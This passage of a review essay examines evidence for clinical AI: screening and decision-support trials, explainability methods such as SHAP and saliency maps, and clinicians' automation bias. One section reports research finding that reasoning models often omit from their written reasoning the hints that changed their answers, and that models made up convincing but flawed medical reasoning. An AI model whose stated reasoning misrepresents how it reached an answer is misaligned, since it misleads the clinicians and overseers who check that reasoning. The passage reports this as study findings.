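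The panel considers a real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But overdiagnosed cancers also tend to be small and confined to the breast. Later screening rounds will provide better evidence, because cancers found early should be missing from their counts.

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, with no significant rise in false positives, so a screening programme short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system even if it didn't reduce interval cancers. It is less certain how far the result applies elsewhere. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists in one country. The trial also collected no data on race or ethnicity.

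The German study from the opening section gives some reassurance that the benefit extends to other settings. Science News' *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study* reports one more cancer detected per 1,000 women, in a study of nearly 500,000. However, radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the mammograms read with it may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

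### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Two studies at Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic network, tested nearly the same tool within a few months of each other and reached different conclusions, largely because they measured different things. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. The tool, AI Consult, sends the patient's record to OpenAI's GPT-4o as the officer fills it in. A green light means no concerns, a yellow light offers advice, and a red light opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge.

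*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda, which gave an AI decision support tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. At these rates, clinicians would avoid one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits with the tool.

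The raters saw only the notes, though, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in them, so ratings could improve more than care did. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Penda had this information for fewer than 40% of visits. OpenAI also funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

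A separate trial, which began enrolling patients four days after that study's last visits, tested whether patients did better when their clinicians used AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 103 clinical officers were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, and 9,691 of their patients were followed. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

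Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

Unusually, the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 AI patients and 401 controls, and another supplied 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to return or report problems, the raw totals mix that difference with the tool's effect. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which supports the adjustment. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and added that the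 result was not statistically significant, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that more patients in the AI group had failures.

The trial also can't rule out a useful effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

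As in the first study, the AI group had better notes. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in that group. But the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or detection of malnutrition in children.

Several factors may explain why better notes did not measurably improve health. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so there was little room for improvement, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work. Clinicians also often did not fully follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, but clinicians followed it fully in only 195 and partly in 573.

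Penda had seen the same problem in the earlier study, where it also ran AI Consult silently for the control group to record which alerts those clinicians would have received. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer red alerts unresolved than those who didn't. The gap widened after managers began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their peers. The later trial added no such incentives, so its results better show what happens when a clinic simply turns the tool on.

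Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract but later acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harms. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the control group. The experts judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 of the 1,000 red alerts.

Prospective studies of chatbots that talk to patients have so far been smaller. Hwang (2026), in *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, compared two chatbots with standard care in 45 South Korean dialysis patients, 42 of whom finished the study. Both chatbots drew on the same medical sources, but one also used the patient's clinical data. After four weeks, patients with the personalised chatbot had fewer unmet information needs about drugs and diet than those with the general one. The difference between the personalised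 chatbot and standard care was not statistically significant, but with 14 patients per group, only a very large effect would have reached significance.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at a single hospital. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the preset safety grounds, though they made corrections or additions in as many as six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients benefited. If serious errors occurred in an average of one in 100 conversations, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in 98.

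### What researchers have to report

Readers can judge such studies only if the researchers describe them fully, and each main stage of testing has a reporting standard. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, covers studies that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers should report where the data came from and how they defined the outcome, handled missing values and chose the sample size. They should also report calibration as well as ranking, explain how they addressed fairness between groups of patients, and state whether others can get the code and data.

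DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for small early studies in live care, such as Google's with 98 patients. Researchers who follow it report how clinicians used the system, how often they took its advice, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the system during the study. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to the general standard for randomised trials. Researchers who follow it should state which version of the model they used, how they handled poor-quality inputs, what skills users need and how the output fed into decisions. They should also analyse the model's errors.

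Reporting standards such as CONSORT-AI cover disclosure, so a study can meet all of them with a weak design or a trivial outcome. They do make problems easier to spot. CONSORT-AI requires trials to name the model version, and Agweyu and colleagues, who followed it, named the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. But their trial began enrolling patients on 22 April, so either the model changed during the trial or a reported date is wrong.

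### Does every tool need a randomised trial?

Many plausible treatments have failed in trials, and the Penda results show that the same can happen with software. If the research had stopped at the physicians' ratings of the notes, AI Consult would look like a proven way to improve patients' health. A trial also tests the software as it is used, including the effects of staff ignoring an alert or a second radiologist no longer reading most mammograms.

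The main objections to large trials are cost and delay. MASAI's primary result appeared almost five years after the first woman joined. Rare outcomes require enormous samples, and Agweyu and colleagues decided against extending their trial because of the resources it would take. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the model, such as the quality of a note, and outcomes with more clinical meaning, such as death, which many other things affect. The FDA also lists far too many AI devices to run a large trial of each.

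The model may also be out of date before the results appear. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one point in time. Newer models are probably better, but an update may not improve the outcome that a trial measured. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of Transpara, the mammography program used in MASAI, with version 2.1 on past Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, the type counted in MASAI's primary outcome, which radiologists had not found at screening. It gave the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the old version.

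Trials need not always be slow or expensive. Penda already planned to introduce AI Consult gradually, and by choosing at random which clinicians got it first, it could make a fair comparison using records it already kept. Most hospitals could do the same when they can't train all their staff at once. Randomised trials of language models are also becoming more common, and three more appeared in January and February 2026. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a model for referrals. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one for primary care, and *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested one for difficult heart cases.

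A sensible compromise is to require a randomised trial when a tool takes on a new role that could seriously harm patients, such as replacing a radiologist or guiding treatment. Later versions in the same role could go through cheaper tests that compare them with the trialled version, using cases that include some clinicians missed. Software that formats referral letters needs much less evidence. The law often requires less than this compromise would.

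In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a more general argument for judging medical AI by its results. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective, and London proposed treating machine learning models that nobody fully understands in a similar way. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, accept the comparison as a guide to research but don't think it proves that methods such as randomised trials will work as well for models as they have for drugs. Unlike the contents of a tablet, a model's accuracy can change from one hospital to the next. If nobody knows which features the model relies on, it is hard to predict where a good trial result will stop applying.

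## Must a clinical model be explainable?

Many doctors and ethicists want to know why a model gave a particular answer, as well as how often it is right. Many models are too complex for anyone to say why. An image classifier may contain millions of adjustable numbers, and a risk score such as eCARTv5 combines many decision trees, so even their developers can't follow a prediction from input to output. Researchers call such models black boxes. Some also use the term for a simple model whose maker keeps the details secret, such as Epic's first sepsis model, which was proprietary but little more than a weighted sum.

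### What explanations are for

Developers want explanations so that they can find faults. If a network has learned to recognise the hospital from markers at the edge of an X-ray, a picture of the pixels that influenced its output could reveal the problem before anyone uses the network on patients.

A doctor wants an explanation that helps her judge one case. Suppose a sepsis alert fires mainly because of a high lactate, and the doctor knows that the patient has just had a seizure, which also raises lactate. If she can see what triggered the alert, she can discount it. The patient may want to know why the doctor recommends a treatment. If the patient dies, the family may want to know whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company was at fault.

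An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another. For example, one that helps an engineer may mean nothing to a doctor. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes the philosopher Carl Zednik, who thinks there are many black box problems, "one for every stakeholder".

Clinicians don't always want what developers expect. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians in intensive and emergency care at a Toronto children's hospital. The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables had driven a prediction and how certain it was, but had no time to look through similar past cases. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a team that gave clinicians a model's estimates of cerebral palsy risk without explanation, to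 see what they would ask for. The clinicians wanted to compare the model's judgement with their own, whereas the developers had assumed they would want to know about its inner workings. When one clinician saw signs of the condition and two did not, they went back to the part of the recording where she had seen them.

### Models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. These are models simple enough that a person can follow how the inputs produce the output. Examples include a short list of if-then rules and a points score like NEWS. The explanation is the model's own calculation, so it can't misdescribe the model. A doctor can see which inputs the model uses and allow for anything it leaves out.

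Rudin also points out that data-entry errors add up. If each value has a 1% chance of being wrong, a model with 97 inputs, such as eCARTv5, will use at least one wrong value for about 62% of patients, compared with 7% for a score with seven inputs. One wrong value usually matters less among 97 than among seven, but it is much harder to spot.

Inspecting a model can reveal faults that testing misses. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from hospital records to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Using such a model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Tests on stored cases would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same extra treatment.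 Caruana's team used an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each variable and the effects of some pairs of variables, so they could see the effect of asthma and correct it.

Alex John London, who compared black boxes with drugs that work for unknown reasons, draws a different lesson from this case. He argues that the prediction was right for patients who get the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. That is true, but someone at the hospital still has to notice that sending patients home is a different decision, and seeing an odd asthma curve is a good way to do so.

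### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, at least for structured data such as vital signs and laboratory results. The pneumonia data support her. The additive model had an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 0.84 for plain logistic regression. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin also found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more from understanding the results, which let them correct errors in the data.

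Newer clinical evidence is mostly consistent with this. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, cite several recent studies in which a penalised logistic regression matched or nearly matched complex models. They also warn that interpretable models may lose 5% to 10% of their ability to rank patients, so the loss depends on the task.

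Comparisons between commercial products can exaggerate how much performance is lost by using a readable model. eCARTv5 ranks patients better than NEWS, for example, but it also uses far more of the patient's record. The two versions of Epic's sepsis model also differ in more than complexity. To measure the loss, a developer has to fit a readable model and a more complex one to the same data.

In 2024, Donnelly and colleagues, including Rudin, made this kind of comparison for images. They simplified Mirai, a neural network that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms. Their version, AsymMirai, bases its prediction on differences between matching areas of the left and right breasts and can show the radiologist where the difference is. On more than 200,000 mammograms, AsymMirai's AUROC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years,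 compared with 0.71. AsymMirai is only partly readable, since a neural network still measures the differences.

A loss of 0.05 would matter in a screening programme, so the trade-off seems real for images, though it is often negligible for health records. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu agree in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that interpretable models are worth having where developers can build them, but think this is difficult for images and text. Nobody has an interpretable model that can do what a large language model does.

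Rudin's proposal therefore works best for risk scores. A hospital could reasonably ask the vendor of a complex score how a simple model performed on the same data. If the difference is 0.01, the vendor has little reason to sell a black box except a commercial one. Rudin admits that the commercial motive is a serious obstacle, because a company can't easily charge for a formula that fits on a card.

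### How software explains a complex model

The alternative is to keep the complex model and use a separate method to explain its output after the prediction. These post-hoc explanations are of several kinds.

A saliency map colours an image to show which parts most influenced the model's score. For the simplest kind, software calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, does a similar calculation on a late layer of the network, which gives a smoother but coarser map.

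LIME, a method for explaining the output of any type of model, makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results and reports the weights. Babic and colleagues compare this with drawing a straight line that touches a curve at one point. The weighted sum may describe the model well for this patient but poorly for another.

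Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among the players. SHAP, the software that most medical researchers use for them, divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model gives a baseline risk of 10%. A patient's high lactate alone would raise it to 30%, her age alone would raise it to 20%, and the two together raise it to 50%. The credit each one gets depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

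| Order | Points added by lactate | Points added by age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 (from 10% to 30%) | 20 (from 30% to 50%) |
| Age first | 30 (from 20% to 50%) | 10 (from 10% to 20%) |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

The credits always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, which is 40 points here. With many inputs, there are too many orders to try, so software usually approximates the average.

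If the doctor knows that a seizure caused the high lactate, she may want to know the risk without it. The model would put that risk at 20%, but she could easily misread the 25 points for lactate and subtract them from 50 to get 25%. The two figures differ because ten of the 40 points come from the combination of high lactate and old age, and the Shapley method splits those ten equally between the two.

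A counterfactual explanation answers her question directly by describing a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result. If the alert fires at a risk of 25%, a normal lactate would have prevented it by lowering the predicted risk to 20%. A younger age would not have been enough, because the lactate alone gives a risk of 30%. Software finds such changes by searching through altered versions of the record, and developers usually have to rule out absurd ones, such as making the patient younger. A counterfactual describes the model and doesn't predict the effect of treatment, so lowering the patient's lactate would stop the alert but wouldn't necessarily cure the infection.

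### Do the explanations match the model?

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation always agreed with the model, hospitals could use the explanation instead of the model. Even one that agrees with the model for 90% of patients misleads for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which group her patient is in. An explanation can also match the model's output while using different features. For example, a model might use only age and past illness, but a second model could reproduce most of its predictions from race, because race is correlated with both. Someone who took the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly conclude that the first used race.

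*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an approximate explanation can still be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. The paper cites an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. This is a good answer to the claim that an explanation has to be perfect, but it doesn't help a doctor with one patient unless someone has measured how often the explanation is wrong.

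In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation maps by replacing the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains its reasoning should change completely. Some methods passed, including Grad-CAM, but others kept producing much the same convincing maps because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the image. Passing is a minimum requirement, since it shows only that a map depends on what the network has learned.

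In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared saliency maps for chest X-rays with the areas that radiologists had marked. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease, especially for small findings and those with complex shapes. This is a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease, but it is less clear evidence that they misrepresent what the classifier relies on. If a network relies on a marker in the corner of the image, an accurate map will highlight that corner instead of the area radiologists marked.

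The problems remain in current medical work. Wang and colleagues, who searched the literature up to March 2026, point out that a heat map can highlight anatomically sensible areas and still misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. SHAP can divide credit almost arbitrarily between measurements that rise and fall together, such as systolic and mean blood pressure, so a doctor may think that one matters and the other doesn't. LIME can give different explanations for the same patient when it draws a different random sample of altered records. Bobes-Bascarán, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics*, report that SHAP results also vary between runs. They cite another team that altered a model to change its explanations with little loss of accuracy, a method a vendor could use to hide a model's reliance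 on race.

These weaknesses matter less when explanations are used to find a model's faults than when they are used to assess patients. If a heat map highlights the corner of an X-ray, a developer can cover the corner and run the model again, so some false leads do little harm. But a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that the model has no faults. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may fail to reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts.

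A doctor at the bedside can't run such experiments. Explanations might still improve her decisions, but studies of this have had mixed results, and Wang and colleagues found no prospective trial in anaesthesia or surgery that compared the same model with and without explanations. When time is short, an explanation can also hinder her. In *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?*, Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler (2024) think that a well-designed black box may then be ethically preferable to a weaker system with explanations.

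### A language model's own account

Language models can explain their answers in words, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is more text from the same model, and it is not guaranteed to describe accurately how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The questions were not about patients and both models are now old, so the rates for current clinical tools could be quite different.

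*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* found similar evidence on medical benchmarks. Models often guessed the right answer with key inputs removed, and they made up convincing but flawed reasoning. If a model gives the same diagnosis with or without the scan, its account of how the scan led to that diagnosis can't be complete.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer, but it can still be useful. Step-by-step reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro's medical answers more accurate, and a doctor can check each statement in it against the patient's record or a guideline. If the reasoning lists a potassium of 6.1 and the laboratory reported 4.1, she has found an error. She should treat the text as an argument to check, since a sound argument supports the diagnosis even if the model reached it another way. However, she can't check the hint or shortcut that determined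 the answer if the text leaves it out.

### Testing instead of explaining

London thinks that demanding explanations can harm patients if it leads hospitals to choose a less accurate model. A convincing explanation can also mislead. Doctors once reasoned that radical mastectomy should stop breast cancer from returning because it removed as much tissue as possible. Trials eventually showed that this was wrong, but only after many women had undergone a more damaging operation than they needed. *“Just” accuracy?* defends explanations for decisions about who gets scarce care, but accepts London's point that doctors often can't say how a treatment works.

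Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion because they think current explanation methods are too weak to be likely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead. A heat map may show that a network relied on the lower left lung, but not what it detected there, so the doctor has to guess and may assume whatever finding makes the diagnosis look right.

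Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this position a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

- checks of the software against known solutions and real data
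- tests of whether results survive changes to the model's assumptions
- a record of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts

Wide use is evidence of a model's reliability only if someone has been measuring the results. Epic's first sepsis model was already in wide use when outsiders found that it performed poorly.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that using a second algorithm to explain the first only moves the problem, because people then need a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a strong argument against LIME or SHAP, but it doesn't apply to the interpretable models Rudin advocates, which need no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency isn't entirely consistent. They present reliabilism as a theory that doesn't require transparency, but later describe transparency as necessary, though not sufficient, to establish that a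 black box is reliable.

A bigger difficulty is that validation covers only the conditions in which it took place. Grote writes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity may undermine two purposes, the ability to work in new settings and good joint decisions by clinicians and machines. Staff who know that their sepsis model treats a lactate order as a warning sign can see in advance that it will fail if lactate testing becomes routine. Otherwise, they will find out when the number of alerts jumps. Local silent trials and continued monitoring reduce this risk, but they detect the problem only after it has started.

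Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, objects to black boxes even when their results are reliable, because a doctor who can't explain a decision gives the patient less effective and less respectful care. Chan would allow them only for patients in dire straits, or when the doctor can independently confirm the answer, as a writer does with a spellchecker. The second exception covers a tool that points out a possible tumour, because the radiologist can look at the same spot. It doesn't cover eCARTv5, because a doctor can't confirm today that a patient has a 14% risk of deteriorating by tomorrow. She can't confirm a NEWS score in that sense either, although she can see how it was calculated. Chan's rule would therefore exclude many useful risk scores unless their developers made them interpretable.

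### What patients need in order to object

Some philosophers base the case for explainability on the patient's right to challenge a decision. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients should be able to contest the system's use of their data, its possible biases, its performance, and how work is divided between it and health professionals. On this view, explanation matters because patients need information about these things to contest them.

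A later paper by Ploug and Holm, *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), lists questions a patient might reasonably ask. Some concern the doctor's thinking, such as what alternatives she considered and why she followed the software's advice. Others concern the software, such as how good it is, who developed it and whether anyone has tested it on people like the patient. SHAP and saliency maps answer almost none of these. A doctor could answer most of them from a good validation report and her own notes, even if the model is a black box.

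Ploug and Holm also argue that current methods don't explain why a system chose one diagnosis over another for a particular patient. This goes too far, because LIME and SHAP do explain individual predictions, however imperfectly, and a counterfactual shows what would have changed the result. But none of these methods weighs two diagnoses against each other as a doctor would.

Patients may care more about accuracy than philosophers expect. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries, in which members of the public heard evidence and discussed several scenarios. The juries favoured accuracy over explanations in health care, but not in areas such as criminal justice. However, a majority preference doesn't settle what a hospital owes a patient who wants to object. Gerdes (2025) warns of a "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows advice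 she doesn't understand and the patient then follows the doctor.

Babic and colleagues would ask for a justification of the decision instead of an explanation of the model. For an algorithm that allocates donor organs, the important question is whether the distribution is fair, and knowing how the software calculated it doesn't answer that. To show that understanding need not create trust, they imagine a simple and otherwise fair algorithm that lowers a patient's chances if they drive a red sports car. The example also shows why transparency is valuable, since people can object to the rule only because they can see it. In a black box, the same rule might go unnoticed for years, particularly if few patients drove such cars.

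Responsibility doesn't seem to require an explanation of every prediction. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners without fully understanding them. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can usually trace a distorted scan to its cause, while the makers of a neural network often can't say why it missed a tumour. But if a hospital records the model version, the inputs, the output and what the doctor did next, investigators can often tell whether the doctor ignored a correct warning, the hospital used the tool on patients it wasn't meant for, or the model failed on a case it should have handled.

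Durán and Jongsma note that, given the same sepsis score for a preterm baby, one doctor might give antibiotics at once and another might wait for symptoms. Both can defend their choice. Parents who disagree with the decision need to hear the doctor's reasons and the risks of each option, which a breakdown of the score would not give them. They might ask for a second opinion, but that is an independent check only if the second doctor examines the baby before seeing the score.

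## Do clinicians catch the model's mistakes?

In most deployments, the main safeguard against a wrong output is the clinician who receives it and is expected to correct it. Hospitals rarely have a second doctor examine the patient before seeing the model's score. To catch a mistake, the clinician needs independent information, such as how the patient looks or what he said about his symptoms. She also needs time to think, enough skill to find the right answer herself, and some reason to suspect that this particular output is wrong.

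These conditions may not hold in the cases where the model performs worst. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model that gave good treatment advice overall but did worse in complex cases. Physicians who decided such cases without AI chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. A trial registry entry reproduced by Veeva lists likely contributors, including tiredness on long shifts and a feeling that someone else shares the responsibility. Clinicians also make the opposite mistake. At Penda Health, they often didn't fully follow warnings that experts considered sound.

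### Heat maps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this question, run in 2022 and early 2023. The researchers gave 457 US hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas behind each prediction.

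Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. Without heat maps, the benefit of the accurate model would disappear if about one prediction in five were as bad as the biased ones.

The heat maps should have revealed the bias. One model predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that its maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. With biased models, the maps made no statistically significant difference, and the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The maps may have helped, but even a 7.2-point gain would have offset only part of the 11.3-point loss.

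Other image studies also give little reason to rely on such explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's predictions. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps, but this further gain was not significant.

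Explanations can even make people agree too readily. A press release from RSNA, a radiology society, reports that physicians spent less time considering a system's advice and agreed with it more often when the explanation covered the particular result rather than how the system works in general. They were also more accurate when the advice was correct (92.8% against 85.3%), but less accurate when it was wrong (23.6% against 26.1%).

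### Language models that give reasons

Clinicians might catch more mistakes when a language model explains its answer, because a written argument is easier to check than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases that included scans.

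| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

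The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. The prompt that produced the reasoning also made GPT-4 more accurate, which would help radiologists even if they never read the reasoning.

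The researchers tried to separate these effects. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for the model's correctness. It made no significant difference when they kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, although this excluded cases in which AI help mattered more. The evidence that reasoning helps people catch errors is therefore weak. The case against the list of five is stronger. The list may have looked so complete that radiologists stopped considering other possibilities.

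Citing sources has a mixed effect too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answers with citations and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

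In 48 decisions, a physician had the right answer and the model had a wrong one. Physicians who thought that none of the citations supported the model's answer kept their own 23 times out of 25. Physicians who thought that at least one citation supported it kept their own only 8 times out of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so this doesn't prove that citations caused physicians to change their answers. A physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

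*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unaltered ChatGPT advice on six cases, and the other half received advice in which researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Participants could ignore the advice, but about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

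The group that received planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. But both groups used AI, so some of the difference may come from the first group missing out on correct advice, not from being misled by wrong advice. Jabbour's experiment had an unaided baseline, so it is better evidence that wrong advice leaves clinicians worse off than no advice.

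These experiments used written cases, where a mistake harms nobody. In a randomised trial with real patients, Tao and colleagues looked for signs that specialists were copying a language model's referral reports. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who received the reports from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that doctors were not copying the reports wholesale, but a doctor who accepts one wrong suggestion in 50 would hardly change the pattern of her notes. The researchers also did not plant errors to see whether doctors noticed them.

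### Radiologists who gain and radiologists who lose

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a model's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared these readings with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The model had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the participants. Its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average, though an average can hide large differences between clinicians. The clinical history, which the model never saw, reduced their errors by 4%.

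Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of these radiologists separately. They measured error as the gap between a radiologist's estimate and the reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. After adjustment for chance variation, the half who benefited most from the model improved by an average of 0.47 points, while the others got worse by 0.36. These changes are small, but errors without AI were only about 6 to 14 points.

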